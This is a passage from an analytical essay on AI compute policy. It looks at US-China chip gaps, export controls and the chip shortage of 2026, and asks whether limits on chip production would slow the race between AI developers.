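A lag of months is about what we would expect from the difference in chips. The United States has about 7.2 times as much AI computing power as China. Without a cap, the effective compute of the largest runs has grown about 15-fold a year, a rate at which it grows 7.2-fold in just under nine months. Chinese developers would therefore be about nine months behind if they had equally good methods and used the same share of their country's chips for their largest runs. The calculation is crude, because Chinese developers can also copy published methods and rent chips abroad. But it may explain why American leaders don't feel safe despite their large advantage in chips, which gives them a lead of less than a year.

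#### Whether the controls eased the race

American developers didn't use the advantage to slow down. Training compute kept growing about fivefold a year after 2022, and much of American policy aims to extend the lead. Egan, for example, recommends keeping the most advanced training in the United States and its closest allies, and supplying partner countries with less advanced computing power so that they don't turn to China. The controls also didn't address competition among the leading American companies, which Amodei describes as rarely more than a few months apart.

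Export bans have left China with fewer chips than it would otherwise have had, and its developers feel the shortage. Egan quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." But the Chinese government responded by trying harder to catch up. Its main semiconductor investment fund has committed close to $100 billion. Epoch AI finds that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed.

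Sources disagree about whether the controls caused this effort. Egan warns that relying too heavily on restrictions encourages other countries to build their own supply chains. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, answers that Chinese companies can't make AI chips at scale without foreign chipmaking equipment, and that Beijing would create demand for Chinese chips even if American ones were available. Beijing's behaviour in 2025 supports the second point. After Washington lifted its restrictions on Nvidia's H20 chip in July, China restricted imports of it.

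The American controls probably strengthened China's determination to make its own chips, but the limits on equipment and memory have so far kept its output small. A Huawei executive said in 2025 that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the controls, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, but Epoch AI's figures for 2026 contradict that.

This matters for any plan to slow chip production without China. Suppose the United States and its allies stopped making AI chips at the end of 2026, and the 55 million H100-equivalents then installed or awaiting installation were divided among countries as they are now. The United States would have about 40 million and China 5.5 million. If Huawei made all of China's new chips and doubled its output every year, China would catch up in 2031. If Huawei's output grew 66 percent a year, the rate expected for 2026, China would catch up in 2032.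 The United States would therefore keep its lead in chips for years after a one-sided halt. But its lead in models is only months, so American leaders would probably feel the pressure long before China caught up in chips.

China could also close some of the gap by buying chips. In January 2026 the American government began to allow some exports of Nvidia's H200. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could permit up to a million of them, which would provide slightly more computing power than Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce all year. The Council on Foreign Relations, another think tank, estimates that if China received three million H200s in 2026, it would gain more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

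### The chip shortage of 2026

For most of 2026, developers everywhere wanted more chips than factories could make. AI chip rental prices rose about 30 percent between January and May. H200 rentals had already gone up during 2025, from about $3.20 to $4.00 an hour by IFP's figures, although rental prices normally fall as newer chips arrive. According to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report by the think tank where Egan works, TSMC reportedly turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity, and analysts cut their forecast of Google's TPU production that year from four million chips to three million.

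According to CNAS, a developer that is short of chips can limit customers' use, raise prices, offer a worse product, train smaller models or cut research. If scarcity eases the race, we would expect developers to have chosen the last two.

The best-documented cuts fell elsewhere. Albergotti (2026) reports in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* that OpenAI shut down its video generator, Sora, to free computing power for other work. In March, Anthropic tightened limits on customers' use of Claude at busy times, even though research and development was taking most of its compute. Nvidia reportedly cancelled its new graphics cards for gamers, which would mean its first year without a new one in nearly three decades.

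The leading developers also kept growing. Figures in Anthropic's prospectus imply that its compute spending rose from about $3.3 billion in the first quarter to $5.6 billion in the second. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. In May, Epoch AI thought both companies could end the year with about four times the computing power they had at the start. In April alone, Anthropic signed large deals with Amazon and Google and added the cloud company CoreWeave as a supplier. Developers didn't choose to slow down, though they may have moved more slowly than they would have with unlimited chips.

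Several laboratories told Albergotti they feared they had spent too little on compute. He thinks the chip shortage may help innovation by forcing companies to focus on their best ideas. That fits the objection that scarcity intensifies competition, although nobody has shown that the shortage made algorithms improve faster in 2026.

The claim that scarcity leaves fewer competitors has more support. SpaceXAI rented some of its capacity to Anthropic, a competitor. Epoch AI expected OpenAI and Anthropic to increase their share of the world's computing power, and CNAS warned that high prices could shut out academic researchers. Fewer leading developers would make an agreement easier to negotiate. But the shortage moved chips towards two companies that were already competing closely, and neither hurried less as a result.

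#### Competition between states for scarce chips

The shortage also put American and Chinese buyers in direct competition. An H200 for China needs the same kind of memory and packaging as the newer B200. IFP estimates that making 100,000 H200s could delay about 75,000 B200s, so the United States would lose 1.7 times as much computing power as China gained. In March, while sales to China were stalled, Nvidia reportedly moved factory capacity from H200s to its next-generation Rubin chips, which American companies had ordered.

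CNAS concludes that every chip exported to China is one fewer for the United States and its allies, and that scarcity makes export controls more urgent. IFP is more cautious about chips that Nvidia has already made. Nvidia had 700,000 H200s in stock in late 2025, and IFP found only weak evidence that American customers wanted them at the price China was paying. IFP agrees with CNAS about new production. A limit on chip production would make this conflict over supply permanent unless governments also agreed how to divide the chips.

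#### What changed when supply eased

The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply by late November 2026. In early December, brokers said that some AI start-ups had rented more servers than they needed, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. These reports cover a few weeks and rely partly on people who trade in chips. If the excess lasts and developers start larger runs and release models faster, then scarcity was holding them back more than their behaviour in the spring suggests.

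However, the shortage arose because demand for chips grew faster than sales, not because manufacture slowed. Epoch AI reports that sales kept growing about 2.5-fold a year. A quota that let the stock of chips grow by 58 percent a year would subject developers to much slower growth for years, and some might give up plans that they only postponed in 2026.

### The missing training cap

Neither case included a training cap, so no developer held chips that it was forbidden to use for larger runs, and none had to decide whether to break a limit or worry that a rival was about to. The central claim for slower manufacture is therefore still untested. It holds that each side is more willing to keep to a cap when the possible jump in training compute is smaller.

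Both limits were also partial. Export controls restricted one country, which could smuggle chips, rent them abroad and build its own industry. They were meant to keep a rival behind, and the rival predictably tried to catch up. A limit that both governments accepted and could check might produce a different response. The shortage affected everyone, but developers expected it to end. TSMC's chief executive said in April that supply could meet demand in 2027, which gave companies a reason to reserve future capacity before their competitors did. A quota that companies could not exceed by paying more would remove much of that incentive, though they might lobby for larger shares instead.

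Governments could judge whether a joint limit was working by looking at how long companies test a finished model before using or releasing it, and how much of their compute they give to safety research. Chip counts alone would be less useful, because a developer can rush or take its time with any number of chips. If testing time and safety compute rose across rival companies after a limit took effect, that would be evidence that developers felt less pressure. Companies don't publish either figure consistently, so regulators would have to start collecting both before the limit began.
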